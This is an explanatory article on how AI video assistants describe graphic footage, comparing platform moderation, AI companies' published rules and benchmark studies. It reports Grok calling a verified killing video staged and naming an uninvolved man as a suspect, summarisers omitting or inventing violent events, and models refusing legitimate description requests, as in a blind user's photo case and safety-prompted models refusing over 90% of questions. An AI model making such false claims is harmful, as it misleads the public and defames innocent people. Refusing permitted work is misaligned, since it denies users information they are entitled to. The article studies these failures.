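# What AI video assistants should say about graphic footage, and what platform moderation teaches

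## Graphic footage, platform moderation and video assistants

Graphic footage is video of real killing, injury, torture, abuse or dead bodies. Platforms that host video, such as YouTube and X, moderate this footage, which means they decide what to allow, restrict, label or remove. A video assistant is an AI system that takes in a video and summarises it, describes it or answers questions about it. Because the assistant doesn't host video, its developer has to decide instead what it should tell someone about a video, how much of the violence it should describe, and when it should decline. Platforms have worked with graphic footage for far longer than assistants have, and some of their experience applies to assistants too.

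On September 10, 2025, a gunman killed the conservative activist Charlie Kirk at Utah Valley University, and videos of the shooting spread on X. Users can question Grok, the assistant made by Elon Musk's company xAI, by tagging it in a reply on X. When one user who had seen the footage asked whether Kirk could have survived, Grok replied that he "survives this one easily", according to Engadget's *Grok claimed the Charlie Kirk assassination video was a 'meme edit'*. *After Kirk Assassination, AI 'Fact Checks' Spread False Claims* (2025), a report by NewsGuard, a company that tracks false news, quotes other replies in which Grok called the video "edited or staged satire". Hany Farid, a Berkeley professor who analysed several of the videos, found no evidence of tampering.

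Apart from the victim's fame, this is the standard case, in which someone has a bystander's recording of a killing and wants to know what happens in it. A decent answer could say in two sentences that a man is speaking when a bullet hits him in the neck, and that he died the same day. Grok gave a wrong answer, but it didn't refuse or dwell on the gore, the two failures people usually worry about with graphic material.

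### Who asks, and with which products

X is the easiest place to observe such questions, because people ask them in public. Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026), in *Asking Grok*, sampled 169,137 exchanges with Grok from March to May 2025 and used another language model to sort them. Requests for information made up 36.6%, requests to verify a claim 17.8%, and requests to explain, summarise or translate a particular item, such as the speech in a video, 4.4%. Crime came up in 11.9% of exchanges and war in 9.5%, with some counted under both. The categories don't separate out graphic footage, so its share is unknown, but even a small share would be a lot of questions. *Fact-check?* (2026) cites a count of 1,555,275 English-language fact-checking requests to Grok and a rival assistant, Perplexity, between February and September 2025.

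Those users mostly want to know whether a clip is real and what it shows. Blind people want to know what everyone else in the room can see, and the National Federation of the Blind has listed a show segment on getting video descriptions from two apps, Seeing AI and PiccyBot. A journalist or war-crimes investigator wants places, times, uniforms and a transcript, perhaps from hours of recordings. A moderator wants to sort a queue without watching all of it. A teacher wants to know whether a clip about a massacre is suitable for a class of fifteen-year-olds, who can also use an assistant on their own phones.

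Most of the big assistants now accept video. ChatGPT does, even on its free plan, though OpenAI's *ChatGPT Image Inputs FAQ* warns that it may not analyse the whole video or interpret the sound correctly. Google's *Upload & analyze files in Gemini Apps* limits video to five minutes for free users and an hour for subscribers on its higher plans. Developers can also send video directly to the Gemini models, which Google says can refer to specific timestamps, as a newsroom tool would need to. The technology site Gizbot reported that Grok can summarise long videos and describe what a phone's camera is pointing at. Anthropic's Claude is the exception. As of May 2026, *Upload files to Claude* listed documents and still images but no video, so a user would have to supply screenshots.

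YouTube puts its assistant under the video, behind a button marked "Ask". YouTube's help page restricts the tool to people over 18 and mostly to paying subscribers in the United States. The subscription requirement looks out of date, since Gülen (2025) reported in *YouTube launches on-screen AI chat that explains videos in real time* that viewers without a subscription could use it in selected regions. More than 20 million people used the tool in December 2025, according to YouTube's letter *From the CEO*, whose sample questions are about song lyrics and recipes. YouTube also promotes the button to learners as a way to simplify terms in academic videos. These can include history lessons with graphic footage.

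### The kinds of footage

Real violence is the broadest category and includes shootings, beatings, fatal crashes, executions and the aftermath of bombings. Extremist material overlaps with it but also includes speeches and recruitment films in which nobody gets hurt. Attacker-filmed footage, recorded by the person carrying out a deadly attack, belongs to both. Sexual abuse covers assaults on adults and child sexual abuse material (CSAM), which is sexual imagery of children and is illegal to make, share or possess in most countries. Cruelty to animals means malicious mistreatment, such as a staged dog fight; YouTube's rules treat ordinary hunting and slaughter separately. Self-harm footage shows people injuring or killing themselves, and the person asking about it may also be in danger.

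None of this applies to fiction, provided the assistant can recognise it as fiction. The British fact-checking organisation Full Fact (2026) found that ChatGPT had presented a scene from an Egyptian television series as real footage of an Israeli soldier knocked down by an artillery blast.

### What a platform can do and what an assistant can do

Moderators have a few ways to respond to an upload. They can allow it, or add a warning screen, which covers the footage with a notice or blur until the viewer chooses to see it. They can set an age restriction, which on YouTube hides the video from anyone who is under 18 or signed out. They can remove the video and penalise the uploader; under YouTube's *Violent or graphic content policies*, three strikes within 90 days can end a channel. Moderators can also report what they found to the police or a child-protection body.

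In hash matching, a platform compares a short digital fingerprint of a file with those of known banned files, so it can catch copies without anyone watching them again. Under a context exception, a platform keeps otherwise banned footage online for its news, educational, documentary, scientific, artistic or public-interest value. YouTube calls its version EDSA, for educational, documentary, scientific and artistic.

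An assistant's options line up with a platform's only roughly.

| Platform | Nearest option for an assistant | Where the match breaks down |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | Describe fully | The video is already complete, while the assistant has to choose every detail it mentions |
| Warning screen | Warn first, then describe | The warning itself can tell the person most of what they need |
| Age restriction | Describe in general terms | A restricted viewer sees nothing, but a general answer still informs |
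| Remove | Decline | The person still has the video |
| Report | Point to help | A report concerns the people in the footage or the uploader; help is for the person asking |

An assistant can vary its level of detail between declining and describing fully, from naming the event to describing the injuries. Some developers have set this level in advance. *Aegis2.0* (2025) is a dataset and risk taxonomy for guardrails, programs that screen an assistant's inputs and outputs. One of its rules, written for still images, bars "vivid or explicit descriptions" of graphic violence and gore but allows general information, including a warning that the content is graphic. That amounts to "warn first" plus "describe in general terms", whoever is asking. The rules AI companies have written for their own assistants vary more.

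An assistant can make two opposite mistakes. It can decline a legitimate request that would do no harm (over-refusal), or it can leave out of its answer something serious that is visible or audible in the video (omission). Platforms are familiar with over-refusal because they often remove footage they should have kept. They have little experience of omission because an unedited video that stays up still shows everything in it.

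### Why describing is not hosting

When a platform removes footage of a murder, it keeps people from coming across it by accident. An assistant that declines to describe the same footage doesn't provide that protection, because the person asking usually has the file already. ChatGPT and Gemini answer in private, and even Grok's public replies mostly serve the person who asked. Bobek and colleagues found that the median Grok reply had 44 views and no likes, reposts or replies, though their sample dates from the first weeks after Grok's arrival in X's threads and habits may have changed. Some people also ask for a description so that they won't have to watch the footage, and a clear answer reduces their exposure.

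These are reasons for an assistant to have looser rules than a platform. They are weaker when someone has only a link to footage they haven't seen, and weaker still when the assistant belongs to the platform. A company that puts an "Ask" button on its videos has already decided who may watch them, and an answer that ignored an age restriction would partly undo that decision.

A second reason for looser rules is that a description doesn't show the images again. "A car hits a cyclist, who doesn't get up" reports the event without the images. People who describe film and television for blind audiences have worked with this difference for years, and their guidance strongly favours describing what is on screen. The FCC, the American communications regulator, includes violence among the visual elements a describer may mention, to give blind viewers an experience comparable to that of sighted viewers.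 San Diego Community College District's *Audio Description Tips! (For Videos You Don't Own)*, adapted in part from Netflix's style guide, tells describers to censor nothing and to be straightforward about violence. University of Illinois' *Learning To See* adds that describers must not omit things for personal reasons. An assistant bound by the *Aegis2.0* rule would break all of this guidance whenever a blind user asked for detail.

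Blind users met the problem early. In September 2023, a member of AppleVis, a forum for blind users of Apple products, asked an app for a closer description of a photo of his wife in a bikini. The app declined, citing the privacy of the person in the photo. His wife, who was sitting next to him, laughed. A beach photo is very different from a video of a killing, but refusing to describe either one denies a blind user information that a sighted user could get by looking.

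The best objection to looser rules for descriptions comes from the describers' own literature. The American Council of the Blind's *Audio Description Standards* (2009) points out that a few well-chosen words can conjure vivid and lasting images. An assistant can therefore distress people with prose, so the level of detail matters. A wound is less disturbing to read about than to see, but description doesn't soften a slogan or a method in the same way, a limit that describers had less reason to consider. A transcript of an attacker's speech carries the same message as the speech, and a precise account of the method in a self-harm video may be as usable as the video. The case for looser rules covers only the harm of seeing, so an assistant should be about as cautious as a platform with propaganda and methods.

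The assistant can also ask why someone wants to know and add context, whereas a platform has to judge an upload as it stands. For graphic violence, YouTube's *A look at how we treat educational, documentary, scientific, and artistic content* requires the context to be in the images or sound of the video itself, so a raw phone clip of a massacre may fail even with a careful written description. An assistant given the same clip can add the place, the date and what courts or reporters have established since. Its ability to supply the context a platform would need to grant an exception is another reason for looser rules.

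Asking about purpose is less useful than it seems, though, because anyone can claim to be a journalist and some users will leave rather than answer. In the sample from Bobek and colleagues, 76.8% of users appeared with only one prompt. The real share of one-time users must be lower, since a sample misses some of each person's prompts, but an assistant on X still can't count on a second message. Asking makes sense when the answer would change what the assistant says, for example when a request for injury details could come from a forensic trainee or from someone looking for gore. The user's purpose would rarely change the response to "what happens in this video?"

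But there is also one strong reason for strictness, which is that an assistant makes claims about what happened, and those claims can be false. A host can make mistakes too, by removing the wrong video or attaching a bad label, but leaving a clip online doesn't assert anything about it. Kirk's case wasn't the only one. The Standard's *Grok spews misinformation about deadly Australia shooting* reports that after the Bondi Beach shooting in December 2025, Grok dismissed a verified clip of a man confronting an attacker as an old video of someone climbing a palm tree.

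Timing makes this worse, because people ask the assistant when reliable reporting is scarcest. In the *Asking Grok* data, requests for verification came a median of about six hours after the post. The first helpful Community Note, a correction written by X users, took a median of 21 hours.

It is harder to say how often assistants make such mistakes. Full Fact recorded 39 major errors, many about misidentified footage, while questioning Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT over five months, but it doesn't report how many questions it asked, so we can't calculate an error rate. Google objected that the Gemini models were out of date and said that its website consistently debunked the same claims on a retest. OpenAI objected that the prompts contained links to social media posts instead of the image or video files. OpenAI's objection seems right, since a test can't measure how well a model reads footage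 it never received. But people do paste links, and the answer could have stated that the model hadn't seen the video. *Fact-check?* also relays a comparison on 188 posts in which Grok-3's verdicts matched a professional fact-checker's 57.9% of the time. The fact-checkers agreed with one another only 59.3% of the time, so a confident verdict on such posts is risky for anybody.

The most harmful errors are about people. When asked about a rumour, Grok named a 77-year-old retired banker as the suspect in Kirk's killing and cited CNN and The New York Times, neither of which had reported it. The man said he had been in Toronto. PolitiFact reported that after a federal immigration agent shot Renee Good, users asked Grok to reveal the agent's face, and it produced someone else's. A smaller detail, such as what someone is holding, can matter as much. When federal agents killed Alex Pretti in Minneapolis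 in January 2026, the videos showed a phone in his hand before agents tackled him, but an AI-made image that circulated afterwards showed a gun.

So the stricter rule should apply to claims about who someone is, where and when a clip comes from, whether it is authentic and who is to blame. It is no reason to describe less of what is plainly visible. If an assistant has only one blurred frame, "he is holding a dark object that I can't identify" is a better answer than "phone" or "gun", and a much better one than a refusal.

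## The rules AI companies have written for their assistants

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all publish rules relevant to graphic footage. Google's *Policy guidelines for the Gemini app* and OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) set out how the model should behave. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, written for customers, lists what people may not do with Claude. Its wording on gore is much looser than in the June 2024 version (Anthropic, *Usage Policy*, 2024).

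A rule for the model changes the answer someone gets, while a customer who breaks a rule for customers can lose their account. Google also has rules for customers in its *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* (2024), which forbids generating or distributing content that facilitates violence but doesn't mention gore. Asking Gemini to describe a killing therefore doesn't break that policy, but Gemini may still decline because of Google's guidelines for the model.

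| Rule | What the clause on gore bars | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Google, Gemini guidelines | Describing or depicting "sensational, shocking, or gratuitous violence", real or fictional | Google weighs context, such as educational, documentary, artistic or scientific uses |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | Generating extreme gore in text, sound or images | Scientific, historical, news, artistic and similar contexts; work on material the user supplies |
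| Anthropic, June 2024 | Promoting, trivializing or depicting graphic violence or gratuitous gore | None in the clause |
| Anthropic, current | Promoting, trivializing or glorifying graphic violence or gore | None in the clause |

### Google's ban on describing

Google's wording is the strictest of the current rules because it explicitly treats describing the same as depicting, so a sentence about a wound falls under the same ban as a picture of one.

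How much Google's guideline forbids depends on whether adjectives such as "shocking" apply to the violence or to the account of it. On the first reading, Gemini can't describe any massacre, because every massacre is shocking. On the second, it can describe one soberly but not luridly. One of Google's examples is "excessive blood, gore, or injuries", which makes sense for an invented scene, where somebody chose how much blood to include, but nobody made that choice in a phone recording of a shooting. In a description of that recording, "excessive" can only sensibly mean more detail than the answer needs. Applying the adjectives to the account is the better reading, but a model trained on the guideline could learn the other one.

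Google adds that "context matters" and names the same four kinds of use as YouTube's EDSA exception. News is missing from the list, though "documentary" probably covers it. Google says it considers these uses when it evaluates outputs. That describes how Google will judge an answer afterwards, but it gives the model little help when a user sends a clip of a shooting without explanation.

The guidelines are more useful on accuracy. Google tells Gemini to avoid factual errors that could cause serious harm, such as "inaccurate news about ongoing violence". Grok's replies about the Kirk video would have broken that rule, though it doesn't apply to xAI. OpenAI's list of errors a model can make includes damaging falsehoods about a person that then spread on social media.

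### OpenAI's two ways to allow an answer

OpenAI gives each rule in the Model Spec a level of authority. Nobody can override a root rule in a conversation. Only OpenAI can change a system rule, and it can vary the rule by product or by the user's age. Developers and users can change most of the rest. The clause on gore is a system rule, so a company that builds a tool for war-crimes investigators can't switch it off and has to rely on the clause's exceptions.

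OpenAI bars "extreme gore" except in contexts where it is appropriate, such as news and history. An assistant can answer most questions about graphic footage without relying on this exception, since "a man is shot in the neck and dies" isn't extreme gore by any ordinary standard. The exception matters when a user wants the injuries described. The same clause covers depictions of non-consensual sexual acts, so whether an assistant may describe a filmed sexual assault on an adult also depends on context.

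The other exception is for transformation, OpenAI's term for work on material the user supplies, such as summarising or translating it. OpenAI tells the model to comply with "limited requests" of this sort even when the output would otherwise be prohibited. It reasons that someone who already has the material gains little extra power to do harm, that other tools can translate or reformat text, and that content moderators have good reasons to want sensitive material classified.

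OpenAI seems to have had text in mind, since its list of tasks ends with improving the grammar of "user-provided text". Three of OpenAI's conditions also matter for video.

OpenAI's transformation exception applies only to content the user supplies directly. The model may not use a link or a title to fetch material that would otherwise be off limits. The exception therefore covers an uploaded clip of an execution, but if the user pastes a link to the same clip, only the context exception can apply.

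The model may output only what is in the user's material. It may describe a wound that is visible in the video, but it may not invent more vivid details, even when a user uploads footage of a real death and asks for a gorier retelling.

OpenAI's rules also say the model shouldn't "create or infer missing parts" of disallowed content. OpenAI was probably thinking of cases like a missing step in a bomb recipe. But video assistants often use frame sampling, so the model receives only some of a video's still images. If one frame shows a raised gun and the next shows a man on the ground, "The gunman shot him" fills in a part the model never received. Applied literally, the condition would require the assistant to describe the two frames and say that it didn't see what happened between them, which is also the more accurate answer.

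Sexual content involving minors is the only kind that OpenAI bans even when a model is transforming material the user supplied, such as by summarising or translating it. The ban allows non-graphic discussion in educational settings and in people's accounts of harm done to them. A model could therefore summarise a documentary in which survivors of child abuse talk about what happened, as long as the summary is factual in tone and leaves out sexual detail.

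OpenAI has a root rule against content that praises, endorses or aids violent extremist agendas, but it allows factual and critical discussion. Its examples include two answers that quote the same antisemitic slogan. OpenAI approves of the one that labels the slogan as propaganda and explains why it dehumanises people. It counts the other answer, which says only that the slogan was common in a particular decade, as a violation.

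It is unclear whether this rule lets an assistant provide a bare transcript of an extremist speech that a user uploads. OpenAI places the rule among those on sensitive content, which a request to transform user-supplied material can override, so a bare transcript appears to be allowed. Yet the example with the slogan suggests that quoting propaganda without comment is wrong. An assistant can satisfy both by transcribing the speech and adding a line about who is speaking and what the group has done.

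OpenAI published a new version of the Spec on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes it as built around five values, the first being faithfulness to human intent. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI added a subsection called "consider context carefully", adjusted some defaults and retired most of its style guidance. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new version with the previous one and found that the red lines were unchanged, the order of authority was fundamentally the same and the document as a whole was "similar".

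The clauses on gore, extremism and transformation therefore probably survive in some form, though their wording is unconfirmed. The gore clause is the most likely to have changed, because OpenAI said in the 2025 version that it was exploring how to let adults generate gore in suitable contexts, and the "adjusted" defaults could include that.

### What Anthropic took out

In 2024 Anthropic told customers not to generate "violent or gory content that is inspired by real acts of violence". The rule was presumably aimed at content such as a torture story based on a real murder. Read literally, it also covered an honest summary of a real killing, and was stricter about that summary than about an invented fight. The 2024 policy separately barred content depicting sexual violence or cruelty to animals, which would have ruled out a neutral description of a filmed dog fight.

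Anthropic has since dropped the clause about real acts and replaced "depict" with "glorify". The current clause is about the attitude taken towards violence. A user may ask what happens in a series of stills from an execution, but may not ask for a comic version of it.

Anthropic's current policy regulates customers, so it doesn't settle how much Claude should say about graphic footage. Anthropic has a separate constitution for Claude, which Mowshowitz says emphasizes character and virtue, in contrast to OpenAI's rules.

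Anthropic is much stricter about identifying people. It prohibits using Claude for facial recognition, or to track people without their consent, including through past recordings. Journalism and content moderation are exempt only if they don't serve one of the prohibited purposes. These rules draw about the right line for graphic footage. A reporter with screenshots from a massacre could ask about the uniforms, the weapons and the writing on a wall, but couldn't ask Claude to match a soldier's face to a name.

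Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI also relaxed its treatment of sexual and violent content in the February 2025 update to the Model Spec, which OpenAI called a move away from "AI paternalism". Other companies are writing such documents too, including Microsoft, which published its own in September 2026, according to *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026).

### Rules for making, used for describing

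Most of these clauses are about creating content, and their verbs are "generate", "create", "promote" and "depict". They work well when a user wants a horror scene, because the model can write a less bloody one without misleading anyone. But if an assistant describing a real recording tones down a killing until it sounds like a scuffle, the user will believe something false.

The clauses on gore set a maximum level of detail but no minimum. If someone asks what happens in a video of a rally, the assistant can mention the speaker, the crowd and the weather but leave out the gunshot without breaking any of these clauses. General rules about honesty might prohibit the omission, but a model that has learned to avoid mentioning violence may treat it as the safe choice.

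OpenAI's rule for legal restrictions is a better model for handling omissions. When local law forces OpenAI to leave out something the Spec would otherwise allow, every affected answer must state what type of information is missing and why. The same rule would work just as well for gore. An assistant could say in one sentence, "I've left out the details of his injuries, and I can describe them if you want," and let the user decide.

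OpenAI also addresses what a model should mention without being asked. If a user streaming live video stands under scaffolding that looks about to fall, the model should speak up. If the user walks away from a pan on a lit stove, it should stay quiet until there is dark smoke. These examples concern danger to the person holding the camera. A recording of last week's shooting poses no such danger, and the examples don't cover whether the model should mention a body in the background when the user asked only about a car.

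### An assistant inside YouTube

YouTube's violence policy covers "any other YouTube product or feature". Read literally, that holds answers from the "Ask" button under a video to the same standard as uploads. YouTube probably meant features where users post content, because the policy's penalties are strikes against a channel, and an assistant's answer has no uploader to penalise.

If the policy does apply, it gives the assistant little reason to refuse, since the footage is already on YouTube. The exception is a clip that is still up only because no moderator has caught it yet. The assistant may be the first system to examine such a clip closely, and YouTube could reasonably want it to flag the video as well as answer the question.

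YouTube may have kept a clip of a massacre because a narrator explains it, but a two-sentence answer about the killing leaves out the narrator's explanation. The assistant then has to supply the context itself, for example by mentioning that the clip comes from a documentary about the killers' trial.

Google owns YouTube and wrote the Gemini guidelines for the Gemini app. If it applied the strictest reading of them to YouTube's "Ask" assistant, YouTube could host a war documentary that the assistant wasn't allowed to describe, and Google would find that restriction hard to explain to viewers.

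### Three ways to set the rule

An assistant's developer could apply the video host's rule to the description. If YouTube would remove a video, the assistant would decline to describe it, and if YouTube would restrict it, the assistant would describe it only in general terms. Google comes closest to this. Its ban covers descriptions as well as depictions, and its list of contexts matches YouTube's EDSA exceptions.

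The best argument for the host's rule is that a platform achieves little by removing an extremist's speech if its assistant will recite the speech on request. Platforms have also spent years learning which cases their categories handle badly, and a developer who starts from scratch will probably repeat some of their mistakes.

Raw footage is the hardest case. Suppose a woman receives a phone clip filmed in her brother's street. She can't face watching it, so she asks an AI assistant whether anyone in it is killed. YouTube might well remove such a clip for lack of context. An assistant that applied YouTube's standard would decline to answer, and she would have to watch the video to find out.

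She would get her answer under the opposite policy, in which the assistant describes anything the user supplies, with a few banned exceptions. OpenAI's transformation exception is close to this, and Anthropic's current clause on gore would allow nearly as much. She wouldn't have to give a reason, and the developer wouldn't have to build a system for judging reasons. OpenAI's argument that the user already has the material is strong when the material is gore.

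The argument is much weaker for footage filmed by an attacker. A user might upload a gunman's livestream, complete with a spoken manifesto, and ask for a clean transcript in six languages. Although the user already has the speech, the translations would make it available to new readers. OpenAI's point that other tools can do the same job is also less convincing for an hour of bad audio than for a page of text. The company's ban on aiding extremist agendas might cover the request, and six languages may not count as "limited", but the assistant would have to notice that the translations were meant for distribution, which it probably wouldn't if the user asked for one language at a time.

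The remaining option is for the assistant to adjust the level of detail to the purpose and audience. Google's line about context, OpenAI's exceptions for news and science, and Anthropic's allowances for journalism and moderation all go some way towards this. People need different things from the same footage, so one fixed level of detail will fail some of them. A forensic trainee needs to know where the bullet went in, while a teacher checking a clip for a class needs to know that a body appears at minute four and would rather not read about the wound.

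This approach fails when an account with no history asks only for a description of exactly what happens to the man in the video. The request could come from the victim's sister or from someone who collects videos of deaths. OpenAI, in its clause on illicit behaviour, tells the model never to ask about intent in order to decide whether to refuse. That rule seems right for gore too, since asking would make the sister justify herself to a machine.

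Newsroom America reports that the 2026 Spec has the model use past conversations and memories to work out what people want. Guessing this way could be worse than asking. If an assistant has gathered from earlier chats that a user is grieving, it might soften a description of footage for them, which is fine, but it might also go too far and leave out the death.

Knowing why someone is asking is more useful for choosing where to start than for deciding who should get an answer. If the person gives no reason, the assistant can say plainly what happened and how the man died. If they then ask about the injuries, it can describe them without asking why.

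## What assistants see, miss and misidentify in violent video

Rules about how to describe a killing only help if the model detects the killing in the video. It usually does, but it receives only part of the video. Software selects some still images, compresses them, adds the sound or a transcript, and passes the result to the model, which writes a few sentences. The killing can be lost at any of these steps, and a model that receives all the right images can still name the wrong city.

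### From the file to the answer

A phone typically records about 30 images a second. Processing them all would take a lot of computing power, and most look almost the same as their neighbours, so developers give the model only some of them, which is called frame sampling. Google's Gemini models take one frame per second by default, though developers can change this, and Google's documentation warns that fast action may lose detail at that rate. Researchers often use fewer frames. *V-DEAL* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) used 8 per clip, and *HarmVideoBench* (Wu, Kang and colleagues, 2026) used 12.

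The software then converts each frame into tokens, the units in which a language model takes in text, pictures and sound. Gemini uses 66 tokens for a frame at its default resolution and 258 at a higher one. If 66 tokens were spread evenly over a full HD frame, they would form a grid of roughly eight by eight, with each cell about 240 pixels wide and 135 high. Models don't divide pictures this neatly, but the estimate gives an idea of how much detail can be lost. An object the size of Alex Pretti's phone, seen from across the street, might fill a small part of one cell.

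Gemini uses another 32 tokens per second for sound. The audio is continuous, so a gunshot that falls between two frames still reaches the model. If a system passes on only a transcript, the model may miss a bang or a scream, because speech recognition is designed to transcribe words. Gemini also reduces the sound to a single channel, so it can't compare left and right to work out where a shot came from.

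At the default settings, ten minutes of video uses 39,600 tokens for the pictures and 19,200 for the sound. At the higher resolution, the total rises from about 59,000 to 174,000. According to Google, a Gemini model with a million-token context window can fit three hours of video at low resolution or one hour at high resolution.

Finally, the model writes its answer, and it may leave out something it has recognised.

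### How often sampling misses an event

If the software takes N evenly spaced frames from a video that lasts T seconds, the frames are T/N seconds apart. For an event that is shorter than this gap and equally likely to happen at any point, the chance that a frame shows it is its length, d seconds, divided by the gap, or dN/T. For a 2-second shot in a 10-minute video sampled 60 times, the gap is 10 seconds and the chance is 20%.

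| Frames from a 10-minute video | Gap | Chance of catching a 0.3-second blow | A 2-second shot | A 10-second beating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 75 seconds | 0.4% | 2.7% | 13% |
| 12 | 50 seconds | 0.6% | 4% | 20% |
| 60 | 10 seconds | 3% | 20% | 100% |
| 600 | 1 second | 30% | 100% | 100% |

Gemini's default of one frame per second is the bottom row. It catches anything that stays on screen for a second, but it misses a quick punch more often than not. Even when it catches an event, the frames may not show what happened. An event of 1.5 seconds gets one frame half the time and two frames the other half, and a single frame of one man bent over another could show an assault or a rescue.

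Sampling matters most when the answer is no. One frame is enough to establish that someone has a gun, but "nobody is hurt" is a claim about the whole video, including the parts the model never received. Suppose the woman who asks whether anyone is killed in the clip from her brother's street uploads ten minutes of video, the assistant gets 60 silent frames, and the only sign of a killing would be on screen for two seconds. If she thought beforehand that there was a 50% chance of a killing, 60 harmless frames should lower her estimate only to 44%. In practice a killing usually leaves longer-lasting signs, such as a body or people running, but the video may not show them if the person filming drops the phone.

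Developers can improve on sampling frames at even intervals. Chen, Pinto and colleagues (2024) argue in *SafeWatch* that even spacing makes a system more likely to miss critical moments. Their guardrail uses a small network to divide a video into events, then takes one frame from each. On SafeWatch-Bench, their collection of 2 million videos in six unsafe categories, it beat earlier guardrails by 28.2%, but it also differs from them in its training and in how it processes policies, so sampling can't account for all of the improvement. One frame per event may be enough to flag a video, but it isn't enough to tell someone what happened.

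*Introducing agentic video understanding with Gemini* (Doshi and Lučić, 2026) describes a newer Google approach in which the model selects which parts of a video to load, at what frame rate, and whether as pictures, sound or transcript. It can return to a suspicious moment and examine it more closely. Google reports up to 7% better accuracy with up to 88% fewer tokens, mostly on long videos. In September 2026, it announced plans to bring the mode to the Gemini app and YouTube's assistant.

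This should help a lot when someone asks directly about violence. It could make omission worse when they don't, because the model loads only what the question requires. If a user asks what a speaker at a rally argued, the transcript may be enough, and the model might never load the frames in which somebody shoots him. A developer could guard against this by adding a pass over the whole video that uses little compute and runs whatever the question.

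The simplest fix for short clips is to sample more frames. Three minutes of phone footage at five frames a second comes to 900 frames, or 59,400 tokens at Gemini's default resolution. The model already uses about that many tokens for ten minutes of ordinary video with sound, so using them here seems reasonable when the question is whether somebody died.

### Recognising violence and mentioning it

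Current models are good at recognising visible harm when asked about it. Wu and colleagues tested 19 models, including closed ones from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, on 4,137 multiple-choice questions about 1,379 harmful videos. The videos cover violence, hate, dangerous stunts and misinformation. Some questions are about what can be seen or heard, some are about the clip's overall message, and some require knowledge from outside the clip. Guessing would score about 25%.

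| | Visible or audible evidence | Meaning within the clip | Outside knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained human annotators | 98.9% | 97.5% | 96.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 84.6% | 65.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 95.4% | 83.4% | 63.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 94.7% | 82.9% | 63.2% |

The scores in the left-hand column are probably a little too high. Another AI model drafted the questions from its own captions before human annotators edited or rejected them, so the test may leave out events that models tend to overlook. The multiple-choice format also helps, because a model that has to choose between "a man is stabbed" and three alternatives gets a strong hint that there may be a stabbing.

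People who ask for a summary don't supply that hint. *UNIVID* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a situation closer to this one. The researchers work for ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, and wanted a model whose captions would help moderators. They had models describe each video in at most 150 words. They then split a human-corrected caption of the same video into separate events and had Gemini judge which of those events the model's description covered. GPT-4.1 mentioned 36.1% of the events that broke platform rules, and Gemini 2.5 Pro mentioned 55.1%. For violence, the figures were 45.9% and 63.8%.

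These are poor results, especially since the models were instructed to look for details that might violate a platform's policy. But they don't show that the models avoided mentioning violations. In the same videos, GPT-4.1 mentioned only 32.8% of the harmless events and Gemini 42.5%, so both were somewhat more likely to report a violation than a harmless event. The 150-word limit also made some omissions unavoidable.

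Refusals account for part of the gap. Yang and colleagues report that closed models refused in 12.9% of cases, which left the caption empty. If that rate applies to GPT-4.1, excluding those cases would raise its score only to about 41%, so most of its misses were in captions it did write.

Both models are several generations old, and Gemini may have had an advantage because it was also the judge. The most useful comparison is between two small models with similar designs. LLaVA-OneVision, an open model not trained on moderation, mentioned 17.8% of violent events, while ByteDance's model, trained on captions that people had corrected and checked against policy, mentioned 56.3%. So developers can train a model to mention violence, and a summariser that leaves out a shooting has often not been trained to recognise that the reader needs to know about it.

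*Failures to Surface Harmful Contents in Video Large Language Models* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that five open models often failed to mention harmful segments that human viewers could see clearly.

Assistants also describe events that aren't in the video. On ByteDance's harmless videos, the judge found support for 95.2% of the events in Gemini's captions but only 65.5% of those in GPT-4.1's. An assistant that scores as low as GPT-4.1 shouldn't describe a killing without some check on its answer.

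### When answering counts as a failure

Safety researchers often test whether a model refuses, so a summariser can score badly just by summarising a video. Zhang and colleagues tested six open models on 5,020 videos from benchmarks of harmful content. They asked two questions about each video, one openly harmful and one that sounded harmless but covered the same topic. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, sorted the responses into refusals, harmful answers and safe answers.

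The models refused an average of 53% of the harmful questions and 14% of the harmless-sounding ones. The share of harmful answers rose from 36% to 48%, which Zhang and colleagues treat as a safety failure.

Poor visual recognition doesn't seem to explain it. When Zhang and colleagues asked the same models about the setting, any visible weapon, physical contact and the number of people, average accuracy ranged from 81% to 96%. On a subset of 300 videos, the models at least partly identified the harmful intent in 82% to 96% of cases. But accuracy may overstate how well the models recognize weapons. All six scored 96% to 98% on that question, but only 0.73 to 0.81 on macro-F1, which counts rare labels as heavily as common ones. You'd expect this gap if most videos contain no weapon and the models do worse on those that do. One model got the number of people right only 39% of the time, which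 would matter if someone asked how many had been shot.

Zhang and colleagues also compared a model's average internal state when it refuses with its state when it doesn't, and measured how far each request moved it towards refusal. Harmful video moved one model, InternVL3.5, towards refusal, but a harmful question moved it further. A harmless question scored −19.3 without video and −0.2 with the harmful video, while a harmful question without video scored 3.7.

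The drop in refusals is a weakness in a model that people might ask for help with a crime, but much of it is what the developer of a summariser should want. If someone uploads a video of a beating and asks what happens in it, the video is harmful in the benchmark's sense, but the question is reasonable and refusing it would be over-refusal. The share of safe answers rose from 11% to 37%, so in net terms about two-thirds of the lost refusals became harmless answers.

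The 48% still matters because, by the test's definition, these answers assisted or encouraged unsafe behaviour, which a summary shouldn't do. But the judge labelled the text of each response, so some accurate accounts of an attack may have counted as harmful because of the events they described. A developer should read a sample of those answers before deciding what to fix.

Zhang and colleagues tried to prevent harmful answers by telling the models to summarise the visual evidence first, consider it together with the question, and refuse unsafe requests. Harmful answers to the harmless-sounding questions fell from 48% to under 1%, but four of the six models now refused more than 90% of the time. With eight worked examples in the prompt, five of the six refused at least 98% of the time. A blind user who asked one of these models to describe a news clip of a bombing would probably get no description.

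Qwen2.5-VL, the exception, gave harmful answers 0.3% of the time and refused only 37%. Most of its other answers were safe. So a model can avoid harm without refusing nearly everything, and a test for summarisers should reward that. The test would have to score whether an answer reports the violence accurately and whether it adds anything dangerous, and count refusals of reasonable questions as errors.

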